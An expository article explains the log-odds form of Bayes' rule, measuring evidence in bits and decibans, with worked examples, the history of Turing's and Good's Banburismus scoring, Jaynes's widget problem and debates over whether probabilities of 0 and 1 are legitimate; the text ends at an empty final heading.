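# The log-odds form of Bayes' rule: measuring evidence in bits

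## How Bayes' rule becomes a sum

Bayes' rule determines how much a new observation should change a belief. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764, after his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Textbooks usually write the rule as a fraction. Using odds instead of probabilities turns the fraction into a multiplication, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The final log-odds are then the starting log-odds plus an amount for each observation. That amount measures the strength of the evidence, most commonly in bits, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

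A guide to Bayes' rule on the website Arbital explains this additive version for beginners. Its log-odds page, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule* (2016), dates from February of that year, and Nate Soares, Eric Rogstad and others edited it until July 2017. Yudkowsky writes about AI and human rationality and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's makers hoped it would become a successor to Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started, later worked with MIRI to copy Arbital's public pages to the forum, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

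### From a fraction to a product

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a statement. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | e) is its probability given that an observation e is true. P(H | e) is defined as P(H and e) divided by P(e), which is the share of the cases where e is true in which H is also true.

Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives an example with an invented disease. Of 100 students, 20 are sick. A test stick turns black for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones have black sticks. A student with a black stick therefore has a chance of 18/42, or 43%, of being sick.

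Odds give the same answer with less work. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, here 20% against 80%, or 1:4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true, here 90% against 30%, or 3:1. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives new odds of 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

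The derivation takes two lines. Since P(H and e) equals both P(H | e) × P(e) and P(e | H) × P(H), Bayes' rule for H is

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e)

and for a rival hypothesis K it is

P(K | e) = P(e | K) × P(K) / P(e).

Divide the first equation by the second. P(e) stands in both, so it cancels:

P(H | e) / P(K | e) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | K)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds after the observation. The right side contains the prior odds, which are the odds before the observation, and the likelihood ratio.

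Losing P(e) is convenient because calculating the overall probability of an observation requires a list of everything that might have produced it, and outside a classroom nobody has that list. The odds form needs only the two hypotheses under comparison. In a murder puzzle from the guide's page on odds, Yudkowsky gives Reverend Green an 80% probability of guilt, Mrs. White 8% and Colonel Mustard 4%, which leaves 8% for everyone else. The weapon turns out to be a wrench. If Green were the murderer, he would use a wrench 60% of the time; White would use one 90% of the time. The odds of Green against White therefore fall from 10:1 to about 6.7:1, whatever the detective thinks about the remaining suspects. The detective cannot turn 6.7:1 into a probability of Green's guilt, however, because Green and White are not the only possibilities. That conversion requires two hypotheses that cover every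 case between them. The simplest way to get such a pair is to compare H with "H is false", and the likelihood ratio is then also called the Bayes factor.

The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, as the guide's oyster puzzle shows. In each of two bays, 11% of oysters hold pearls. In the first bay, 4% of the oysters with pearls are blue, as are 8% of the empty ones; in the second, the figures are 13% and 26%. Blue oysters are more than three times as common in the second bay, but the likelihood ratio is 1:2 in both, so learning that an oyster is blue lowers the chance of a pearl from 11% to just under 6% in either bay.

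### From a product to a sum

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Taking logarithms of the odds form gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds of the hypothesis. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of the evidence, and it is the amount the observation adds to the log-odds. The weight is positive if the observation favours the hypothesis, negative if it favours the rival, and zero if both predict the observation equally well.

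With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The deciban, which Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is ten times the base-10 logarithm, so that 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten and one bit is about 3 decibans. Changing the base changes every term by the same factor, like going from miles to kilometres. (A reader of the guide worried that evidence which cancels over half of a prior in base 10 might cancel less than half in base 2. It cannot; the reader had rounded one of the figures too low.)

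Yudkowsky shows the sum at work on an airport pickup. Andrew or Betty will collect a visitor, and at the start each is equally likely. They own a red car and a blue car. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue one, Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, and Betty is twice as likely to be there already when the visitor comes out. The visitor finds a blue car waiting, and it honks. For the hypothesis that Betty is driving, the account runs:

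- prior log-odds: 0 bits
- blue car: −1 bit
- honking: +2 bits
- already there: +1 bit
- total: 0 − 1 + 2 + 1 = +2 bits

To convert b bits back to a probability, raising 2 to the power b gives the odds, and dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability. Two bits are therefore odds of 2², or 4:1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%. It is easy to forget the division. One reader worked the oyster puzzle in bits, got −4.016, and raised 2 to that power, but mistook the resulting odds of about 0.062 for the probability, which is 0.058. The gap between odds and probability grows quickly for likelier hypotheses.

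| Bits | Decibans | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30.1 | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |
| −3 | −9.0 | 1:8 | 11% |
| −1 | −3.0 | 1:2 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2:1 | 67% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4:1 | 80% |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8:1 | 89% |
| 3.3 | 10 | 10:1 | 91% |
| 5 | 15.1 | 32:1 | 97% |
| 6.6 | 20 | 100:1 | 99% |
| 10 | 30.1 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 60.2 | about 1 million:1 | 99.9999% |

The table applies to evidence as well as belief. The odds column then gives the likelihood ratio, and the probability column gives the probability that someone who started at 50% would reach after seeing the evidence.

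### The log-odds line

Suppose a person starts at 50% and makes five separate observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2:1. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. The increases shrink as the probability approaches 100%, from 17 percentage points for the first observation to 3 for the fifth, although all five are equally strong. In log-odds, each observation adds 1 bit, so the person moves from 0 to 5 bits in equal steps. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 would be infinitely far from the starting point. People disagree about whether anyone should ever hold those probabilities.

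The line also spreads out small probabilities that are close together on the ordinary scale. One in a million and one in a hundred differ by about one percentage point, as do 10% and 11%, but the first gap is 13.3 bits and the second is 0.15. Moving from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000:1, while moving from 10% to 11% takes a ratio of only about 1.1:1.

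A medical example shows how strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis unlikely. Yudkowsky takes a population of blood donors in which about 1 in 100,000 has HIV. He attributes the figures to a study of Chinese donors but marks the reference as missing, so they are best read as an illustration. The screening test comes back positive for 99.7% of infected donors and 0.2% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of about 500:1. In powers of ten, the prior odds are about −5 and the positive result adds about 2.7. The sum is −2.3, or odds of about 1:200, so a donor who tests positive has about a 0.5% chance of being infected.

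Counting people gives the same result. Among a million donors, there are ten infected people, nearly all of whom test positive, and about 2,000 uninfected people who also test positive. The test is good, and 27 decibans is a lot of evidence, but the prior was 50 decibans against infection. Yudkowsky adds that these odds apply to random screening. Someone who takes the test because of a particular worry starts from a different prior, so the same 27 decibans give different final odds.

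A stranger claim might start at −30 bits, or odds of about one to a billion. An observation worth +5 bits, which would lift an even bet to 97%, raises the claim only to −25 bits, or one to about 34 million. The observation is evidence for the claim, but the claim is still almost certainly false. This is the arithmetic behind the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Reaching even odds takes 30 bits in total, which can come from one overwhelming observation or from six independent observations of 5 bits each.

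### When weights add

The pieces of evidence must be independent for this sum to hold. Suppose a blood donor takes the HIV test again and gets a second positive result. If that result added another 2.7, it would bring the total to +0.4 and the probability of infection to about 71%. But if the first result was a false positive caused by something in the donor's blood that reliably upsets the test, the second test will give the same false positive, and it adds next to nothing.

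One version of the sum holds always. For two observations e₁ and e₂, the definition of conditional probability gives P(e₁ and e₂ | H) = P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | H and e₁), and the same for K. Hence

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [P(e₁ | H) / P(e₁ | K)] + log [P(e₂ | H and e₁) / P(e₂ | K and e₁)].

The last term compares how probable the second observation is under each hypothesis, given the first. The term for a third observation would be conditioned on the first two, and so on, so the sum doesn't require the observations to be independent.

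People usually want to take the simpler approach of working out the weight of each observation by itself and adding the weights. That is safe if the observations are conditionally independent under each hypothesis, meaning that, assuming H, learning e₁ does not change the probability of e₂, and the same holds assuming K. The separate weights also add up if e₁ changes the probability of e₂ by the same factor under both hypotheses, but one can't count on that. The airport example relies on conditional independence. Yudkowsky stipulates that Betty is no more likely to be late in the blue car than in the red one.

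The shortcut fails when one newspaper copies another. Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of printing a certain report if the event happened and a 10% chance if it did not. The report has a likelihood ratio of 8:1 and is worth 3 bits. The next day another paper carries the story. If its editors investigated independently and are just as reliable, their report is worth 3 more bits. If they copy whatever the first paper prints, the second report was certain to follow the first whether or not the event happened, so its likelihood ratio is 1:1 and it is worth 0 bits. In that case, a reader who started at −3 bits, or 11%, should now be at 50%, but a reader who counts the 3 bits twice ends up at 89%.

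Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the second paper copies half the time and investigates half the time. Given the first report, the probability of the second is then 90% if the event happened and 55% if it didn't, so the second report adds 0.7 bits of evidence for the event.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* describes a real example from a rationality workshop on its page about multiple hypotheses. One participant took another to a museum and, on a different day, to see their workplace. People started a betting market on whether the two were a couple. Someone estimated that each outing was 12 times as likely for a couple as for two strangers, multiplied 12 by 12 to get 144 (over 7 bits), and concluded that romance was almost certain. The two were childhood acquaintances and were not romantically involved. For the second outing, that person should have asked how likely a pair with no romance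 would be to visit a workplace, given that they had already gone to a museum together for some reason.

A reader disputed this diagnosis in the comments, arguing that the real mistake was forgetting about friends. The two explanations seem equivalent. "Not a couple" includes both strangers and old friends. Within that group, the museum trip makes old friends much more likely than strangers, and old friends visit each other's workplaces.

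Bundles of this kind can make observations dependent even when they are independent under each hypothesis in the bundle, and adding their separate weights can then overstate or understate the evidence. The guide gives the example of a bathtub full of coins, in which half are fair, a third land heads 75% of the time, and a sixth land heads 25% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips tails, heads, tails. The flips are independent for each type of coin, and multiplying through gives a 62% probability that the coin is fair. If the hypotheses are instead "fair" and "not fair", the prior is 0 bits. A tail by itself is worth +0.26 bits for "fair" and a head −0.22, because most of the unfair coins favour heads. These separate weights add up to 0.30 bits, or 55%, which understates the correct total of 0.68 bits. The first tail makes it more likely that the coin, if unfair, favours tails, so the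 head that follows is evidence for a fair coin, worth +0.15 bits rather than −0.22.

Programmers have long accepted this error for the sake of speed. A naive Bayes spam filter treats the words of an email as conditionally independent, an assumption that lecturers at the University of Edinburgh call "drastic and rarely true". An email that mentions a pharmacy is likely to contain the word "pharmaceutical" as well, whether or not it is spam, but the filter counts the two words as separate evidence. Arbital's account describes such filters giving odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to one on emails that are spam perhaps 99.999% of the time. Those odds equal about 332 bits, but the filter's record supports only about 17. The filter still usually sorts email correctly, because sorting depends on the sign of the total, but its odds are far too extreme to use for betting.

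People make the same mistake. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025), a review of what Bayesian analysis can do about sources that are not independent, reports earlier experiments in which lay people underestimated how redundant sources are when they share evidence. Its opening example is two friends who both predict a thunderstorm, where it matters whether each thought it through or both heard the same radio forecast. Shared evidence is only one form of dependence. Two doctors who agree on a diagnosis may have read the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training, and each of these calls for a different calculation.

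Pilditch and colleagues describe cases in which dependent sources carry more information than independent ones, so dependence is not always a reason to discount evidence. Lay people miss these cases too. For example, agreement between two different instruments is usually more informative than repeated readings from one, but when nobody knows whether an instrument works at all, a repeated reading is also evidence that it produces more than noise. With a handful of sources and a known pattern of influence, an analyst can write down the conditional terms. But when the sources belong to a social network in which many of them talk to one another, Pilditch and colleagues say that the standard tool, a diagram of probabilities known as a Bayesian network, cannot represent the situation properly, and they see no full replacement yet. The sum is still valid there, but analysts lack a way to find the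 numbers that go into it.

### Strong evidence and important evidence

Eyal Roth, a reader of the guide, thought the logarithmic scale "dangerously misleading" for another reason. Roth wrote that raising the probability of an event from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ matters much less than raising it from 1% to 10%, though the two look alike on the scale.

The two steps are indeed nearly equal. Going from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ multiplies the odds by ten, which takes 10 decibans of evidence. Going from 1% to 10% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of eleven, which takes 10.4 decibans. Another reader replied in the comments on Arbital's *Bayes' rule* that this is intended, since a tenfold increase in probability means the same thing anywhere, and one only has to "remember where you are on the scale" before reaching a final judgement.

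The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate closely related to Roth's complaint, about whether an observation supports a more probable hypothesis more than a less probable one when both predict it equally well. It does if we measure support by the difference between the probabilities before and after the observation, but not if we measure it by a ratio. The ratio is much more practical for adding up evidence. A laboratory can report that a positive result is worth 27 decibans without knowing anything about the patient, and two doctors who disagree about the patient's prior can both use that figure, whereas the change in probability would differ between them. This advantage shrinks when the rival is a bundle of hypotheses, as with the unfair coins, because the weight of evidence then depends on how probability is divided within the bundle, which people may also disagree about.

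Roth is nonetheless right that the two changes differ enormously in importance. Importance depends on expected gains and losses, which scale with probability, whereas weights of evidence are logarithms of ratios. Suppose someone might lose $1,000. Raising the probability of the loss from 1% to 10% raises the expected loss from $10 to $100, so a $50 precaution that prevents the loss is worth buying at 10% but not at 1%. Raising the probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ adds far less than a cent to the expected loss and affects no decision about $1,000. So a person who has added up the bits still has to convert the total into a probability before multiplying it by the stakes.

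## Weight of evidence in Turing, Good and Jaynes

Alan Turing's section at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, added up weights of evidence by hand for about two years of the Second World War. It was trying to break the Enigma machine that the German navy used to encipher messages. The machine held three wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible wheel orders. The Bombe, Turing's electromechanical search device, took about 20 minutes to test one order, so testing all of them would have taken 112 hours. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that a paper-and-pencil method called Banburismus shortened the search. In favourable cases it identified the right-hand wheel, which left 42 orders, or 14 hours of Bombe time.

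The codebreakers looked for pairs of messages that overlapped, meaning that the machine had gone through the same positions while enciphering part of each. They laid one message above the other, slid it along, and noted where the letters matched. Letters match about once in 17 places if the alignment is right and once in 26 if it is wrong. A match is worth 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or +1.8 decibans, in favour of the alignment, and a mismatch is worth −0.09. Over 200 letters, the maximum length of a message, a correct alignment produces about 12 matches and 188 mismatches, which total only 4 decibans. Turing got more evidence from the same messages by also scoring runs of consecutive matches, which common words make more likely. Enough good alignments showed at which letter the right-hand wheel turned its neighbour, which helped identify the wheel because most wheels did this at different letters.

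The codebreakers wrote the scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing called the unit a ban and a tenth of it a deciban. I. J. Good, a mathematician who arrived in May 1941 and became Turing's main statistical assistant, found entries such as 3.6 on the sheets. He calculated that counting in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers would lose little evidence, and proposed the change. Most scores became single digits, and according to Zabell the change halved the time Banburismus took.

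Turing explained the arithmetic to newcomers in a wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015). His example uses facts he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". A man has died, and the odds that heart failure killed him start at 1:4, or −6 decibans. He died in bed (+4.3), his father died of heart failure (+3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (+10). The total is +12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16:1.

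The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the logarithm in 1878 and called it "weight of evidence" (Good 1979, *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*), but Turing did not know this. Good once thought that Peirce had got the definition wrong, but later credited him with a special case of it. Peirce rejected the Bayesian view of probability and made little of the idea.

After the war Good developed the measure in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He could not mention Banburismus, so he presented the units as borrowed from acoustics. He introduced the running score as a method of quality control and added that it was "clearly not restricted" to that use. In 1976 he spoke publicly for the first time about his work at Bletchley.

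The American physicist E. T. Jaynes taught the same measure in lectures between 1955 and 1964, calling it "evidence" and measuring it in decibels. In a *Comments* section of his textbook, he wrote that "deciban" had not caught on, presumably because nobody could see a reason for the name.

### The die and the widgets

Good's survey *Weight of Evidence*, presented at a conference in 1983, uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so it adds 3 decibans to the log-odds of loading. Any other result has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it subtracts 0.97 decibans.

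The same numbers appear in a factory problem in Jaynes's *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of the textbook. Ten machines each produce one defective widget in six, and an eleventh produces one in three. An inspector picks an unlabelled box and wants to know whether it came from the eleventh machine. The prior odds are 1:10, or −10 decibans. Each defective widget adds 3 decibans and each good one subtracts 1. If five of the first twelve widgets are defective, the total is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibans, or a probability of about 40%.

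The inspector does not have to fix the number of tests beforehand. Jaynes suggests rejecting the box if the total rises above 0, accepting it if the total falls to −13 (a 95% chance that the box is from an ordinary machine), and otherwise testing another widget. Three good widgets in a row are then enough to accept the box, and four defective ones to reject it. The inspector has to set the thresholds according to the costs of mistakes and further tests. Turing used cumulative scores in this way during the war, and the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard invented the method independently.

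### Why a logarithm

Good argued from three requirements that a sensible measure of evidence has to be a logarithm. First, the weight of an observation should depend only on how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Second, the posterior should depend only on the weight and the prior. Third, weights should add, provided that the weight of each new observation takes the earlier ones into account.

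Call the two probabilities a and b. An observation multiplies the odds by a/b. Two observations with the same weight must take any given prior to the same posterior, so they must have the same ratio a/b. Observations with the same ratio also change every prior in the same way, so giving them different weights would record a difference that never affects anyone's beliefs. The weight is therefore a function w of the ratio, and it should increase as the ratio does. Two observations with ratios r and s together multiply the odds by rs, so for weights to add,

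w(rs) = w(r) + w(s).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all positive ratios are logarithms, w(r) = c log r, where the positive constant c sets the unit, such as bits or decibans.

Additivity alone does not lead to this result. The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested measuring support by the difference between the posterior and prior probabilities, and these differences also add up. Two defective widgets raise the probability of the worst machine from 9% to 17% and then to 29%, and the rises of 8 and 12 percentage points add up to the total rise of 20. But the difference also depends on the prior, as in the case of the two doctors, and Good's first requirement rules that out.

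Good also objected that equal differences in probability can require very different amounts of evidence. Raising a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 takes 4.8 decibans, but raising it by another 1/4, to 1, takes an infinite amount. Adding 1/4 to a probability of 0.9 gives 1.15, which is impossible.

At the 1983 conference, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked Good what anyone was supposed to do with a weight of evidence. His example used two linked coins with a 5% chance of both landing heads, a 5% chance of both landing tails, and a 90% chance of landing one each way. If the first coin lands heads, "both coins landed heads" and "the second coin landed heads" become equivalent, yet the weight of evidence from that observation is +3.2 decibans for "both coins landed heads" and −9.5 for "the second coin landed heads". Seidenfeld thought this made the observation evidence both for and against the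 same belief. Good replied that the two hypotheses had started from different priors, 5% and 50%, and had both ended at 10%. The weight is meant to be added to the prior log-odds, which answers Seidenfeld's question.

The economist John Maynard Keynes had used "weight" in another sense, for the total amount of evidence on both sides. In the widget example, the evidence for the worst machine is 15 decibans and the evidence against it is 7, so Good's weight is the difference, 8 decibans. Good suggested that Keynes's weight could be measured by ignoring the signs and adding, which gives 22, though he compared this to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed.

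### How often evidence misleads

An inspector can calculate in advance how a test will change the odds on average. Suppose the box came from an ordinary machine, so the hypothesis "worst machine" is false. One test then multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 2 with probability 1/6 and by 4/5 with probability 5/6. The average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

Turing discovered that the expected factor in favor of a false hypothesis is always 1. The factor for each result is its probability under the false hypothesis divided by its probability under the true one. Taking the expectation multiplies each factor by the result's probability under the true hypothesis, which cancels the denominator. The remaining terms are the probabilities of all the results under the false hypothesis, which add up to 1. Good recommended the theorem as a check on calculations.

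Although the factor for a false hypothesis averages 1, most results lower that hypothesis's odds a little and a few raise them a lot. The theorem also limits how often evidence can be badly misleading. Since factors cannot be negative, a factor that averages 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, so an experiment has at most a 1% chance of producing at least 20 decibans for a false hypothesis over the true one.

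On average, the evidence favours the true hypothesis. A test adds an average of 0.36 decibans to the hypothesis "worst machine" if the box is from the worst machine, and subtracts an average of 0.31 if it is from an ordinary one. Turing proved that the expected weight for a true hypothesis is never negative, and that it is zero only if the observation cannot distinguish the hypotheses. He used the expected weight to judge Banburismus before anyone had tried it.

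At 0.36 decibans per widget, an inspector with a box from the worst machine needs 56 tests to expect 20 decibans. The actual total may be very different. Turing found that if the weight of evidence is normally distributed, its mean determines its spread.

Good's survey gives the proof. Let x be the weight in natural logarithms, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² if the hypothesis is true. The weight contains all the information the evidence gives about the hypothesis, so a weight of x must be eˣ times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying the normal curve by e⁻ˣ therefore gives the distribution of x if the hypothesis is false. The result is another normal curve with the same variance and a mean of μ − σ², multiplied by the constant e^(σ²/2 − μ). The area under a probability curve is 1, so the constant must be 1, and σ² = 2μ. In decibans, the standard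 deviation is then about 3 times the square root of the mean.

For an expected weight of 20 decibans, the standard deviation is about 13. The evidence falls below 7 decibans about one time in six and above 33 about as often. The total is negative about 7% of the time, which means the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis. The widgets behave much like the model, with a standard deviation of 14 decibans over 56 tests and again about a 7% chance of a negative total.

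Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". He was thinking partly of radar, where a false alarm could start a war. Real weights are at best approximately normal, and Good warned that the results can then be even more disturbing. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) also found in simulations that the spread was comparable to the mean, and recommends checking the variance before relying on a Bayes factor for an important decision.

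### Other quantities measured in bits

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication measures information in bits. The information in a result is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so less probable results carry more information. A six carries 2.58 bits if the die is fair, with a probability of 1/6, and 1.58 bits if it is loaded to give a six with probability 1/3. The difference is exactly 1 bit, which is the weight of evidence that a six provides for loading.

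A result can carry a lot of information but little evidence. For a fair die, "it landed on four" carries 2.58 bits of information and "it did not land on six" carries only 0.26. Yet both reports give the same −0.32 bits of evidence for a die loaded to land on six a third of the time, if its other five faces are equally likely. In his survey, Good illustrates the distinction by noting that people may want information about Queen Anne but evidence about whether she is dead.

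Good's 1979 paper gives a formula relating weight of evidence to information. The information that an observation e provides about a hypothesis H is log [P(e | H) / P(e)], and the weight of evidence for H is this amount minus the corresponding amount for "H is false". The information about H depends on the prior. A defective widget provides 0.87 bits of information about "worst machine" if the prior is 1/11 and 0.42 bits if it is 1/2, but its weight is 1 bit in both cases. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good objected on historical grounds to calling the weight "information", because Turing's team had used the weight long before Shannon's work.

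Statisticians sometimes convert p-values into bits as well. A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and its S-value is minus its base-2 logarithm. Suppose 20 throws of the die produce ten sixes. The probability of ten or more with a fair die is about 1/1,670, so the S-value is 10.7 bits. The weight of evidence for the loaded die is about 20 decibans, a Bayes factor of around 100, or 6.6 bits. Most of the difference arises because the weight also depends on the probability of ten sixes with the loaded die, which is only about 5%.

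With enough data, an S-value can count against a hypothesis that the evidence supports. In his survey, Good imagines an urn of 100 balls, some black and some white. Suppose 90,000 draws with replacement give 45,300 black balls. If exactly half the balls are black, the p-value is 0.0455 and the S-value is 4.5 bits, so a researcher using the customary 5% threshold would reject an even split. But under the nearest alternative, 51 black balls, the expected number of black draws is about 45,900, which is twice as far from the result as the 45,000 expected under an even split. The weight of evidence for the even split is at least 8.7 bits relative to any other possible mixture.

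### A third hypothesis

If the inspector tests 50 widgets and all are defective, the log-odds for the machine with one-third defects are −10 + 150 = +140 decibans, which is practical certainty. Yet nobody would believe that only a third of the widgets in that box are defective.

Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective. He gives it a prior of one in a million, or −60 decibans. If every widget tested is defective, the probabilities change as follows:

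| Defective widgets in a row | One-sixth defective | One-third defective | 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 7% | 91% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 63% | 37% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36% | 63% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 16% | 84% |

The weight of a defective widget depends on which rival hypotheses are plausible at the time, as it did with the bathtub of unfair coins. The first defective widget adds 3 decibans to the log-odds of "one-third defective", because the only serious rival is then "one-sixth defective", which makes defects less likely. After seven defective widgets, the 99% hypothesis has begun to matter. It makes defects much more likely, so the eleventh defective widget subtracts 4.7 decibans.

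The weights are constant again if the inspector compares only two hypotheses at a time. Every defective widget adds 3 decibans for a defect rate of one-third against one-sixth, and 4.7 for 99% against one-third. Good recommended working with pairs for this reason. If a jury finds guilt much more likely than innocence, it can then compare guilt with the possibility that someone framed the accused. But the jury still has to combine all the comparisons to get the probability of guilt.

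Jaynes compared a calculation with only two hypotheses to a four-year-old who believes whatever adults say. He did not want to build automatic scepticism into the calculation, because it might then dismiss something startling but true. He left it to the person setting up the problem to include the right alternatives.

Turing gave a similar warning in his wartime paper. He imagined three messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and set the prior probability of a rule requiring this pair at one in five million, or −67 decibans. If the letters are random, each message has a 1 in 676 chance of showing the pair, so each adds 28.3 decibans in favor of the rule. Together with the prior, this gives about +18 decibans, or odds of 60:1 for the rule. Turing called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it considered only a permanent rule and pure chance. The required pair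 might change from day to day, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. He wrote that the possibilities were endless and that a codebreaker always had to allow for theories nobody had yet suggested.

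## How rationalists teach it, and whether it helps

Years before the Arbital guide, Yudkowsky taught the rule with a screening problem in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. Among women aged forty who have routine mammograms, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. According to Yudkowsky, most doctors think that a woman with a positive result has a 70% to 80% chance of cancer, and only about 15% find the right answer, 7.8%. In decibans, the prior is about −20 and the positive result adds about 9, which gives a total of about −11, or odds of 1:12.

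Another puzzle in the essay shows that a single likelihood ratio does not fully describe a test. In each of two barrels, 40% of the eggs contain pearls, and every egg is either blue or red. In the first barrel, 30% of the eggs with pearls are blue, as are 10% of the empty ones. In the second, these figures are 90% and 30%. A blue egg gives +1.6 bits of evidence for a pearl in either barrel. But a red egg gives −0.4 bits in the first barrel, which leaves a 34% chance of a pearl, and −2.8 bits in the second, which leaves a 9% chance.

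Yudkowsky mentioned decibels only in passing, and some readers wanted more. One reader, who found them "extremely intuitive" but "just a little footnote", posted *The Quick Bayes Table* on LessWrong for people without much mathematics. Another reader wrote *likelihood calculation with duobels* for use in daily life. That reader found that odds become unwieldy after several multiplications, but did not know the logarithms needed for decibels.

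Yudkowsky uses bits more in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, where he imagines a lottery that draws six balls from seventy. One of the 131,115,985 possible combinations wins. A player has black boxes that test combinations. Each box always beeps for the winning combination and has a 1/4 chance of beeping for a losing one, independently of the other boxes. A beep therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4:1, or 2 bits.

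The odds that a given combination wins start at 1:131,115,984, or almost exactly −27 bits. Beeps from fourteen boxes add 28 bits and bring the odds to about 2:1. Beeps from seventeen boxes add 34 bits and bring them to 131:1, which leaves less than a 1% chance of being wrong. The first 27 of those 34 bits only bring the odds to even, and the other 7 raise them to 131:1. Yudkowsky warns against stopping early. A losing combination would set off ten boxes only about once in a million trials, but there are so many losing combinations that over a hundred of them would pass.

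The essay defines a bit as Shannon's unit of information and then uses it to measure evidence. The two measures agree in the lottery example because the winning combination always makes the box beep, so the weight of a beep equals the information it carries if the combination is a losing one. Elsewhere they differ, and the shared name causes confusion. In *Help describing decibans?*, a LessWrong user asked for comments on a file format that would record confidence in decibans. The draft included a table that listed 50% as 1 bit and 76% as 2 bits, which is roughly the information gained by learning that such a belief is false. As log-odds, they are 0 and 1.7 bits. One reader asked whether 50% should be 0. Readers also called the table "an effective deterrent from considering Bayesian approaches" and recommended plain percentages.

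### Certainty at infinity

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky uses the log-odds line to argue against absolute certainty. The argument has four premises:

1. Odds and log-odds are as legitimate as probabilities, because each can be converted into the others without loss. Yudkowsky cites Cox's theorem, which shows that all measures of uncertainty that meet certain reasonable conditions are equivalent in this way.
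2. On the log-odds line, the distance between two beliefs is the amount of evidence it takes to get from one to the other.
3. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can take a person there.
4. Infinity does not behave like a number, and 0 and 1 do not behave like other probabilities. Bayes' rule breaks down, for instance, if someone observes a thing to which they had given a probability of 0.

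Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. He admits that mathematicians would then have to rederive the theorems that assume the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. But he argues that in practice nobody has a complete list of outcomes, since a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor.

Commenters on LessWrong replied that a change of scale proves nothing by itself. The log-odds formula works only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it excludes the end points from the start. The odds scale, which is equally legitimate by the first premise, sends 1 to infinity but keeps 0 at 0. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on the second premise. That premise gives good reason to think that evidence can't make an uncertain person certain, but the mathematics still needs 0 and 1. The probability that a coin lands both heads and tails on one flip has to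 be 0, and so does the probability that a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 equals any particular value.

Yudkowsky partly accepted this in the Arbital guide, which allows that an ideal reasoner's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A note suggests that "mere mortals" consider avoiding extreme probabilities even then. The practical advice still holds despite the objection, because someone who starts at minus infinity will stay there even after a thousand bits of contrary evidence. It is therefore unwise to start there on any question that evidence might settle.

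### How much evidence a name carries

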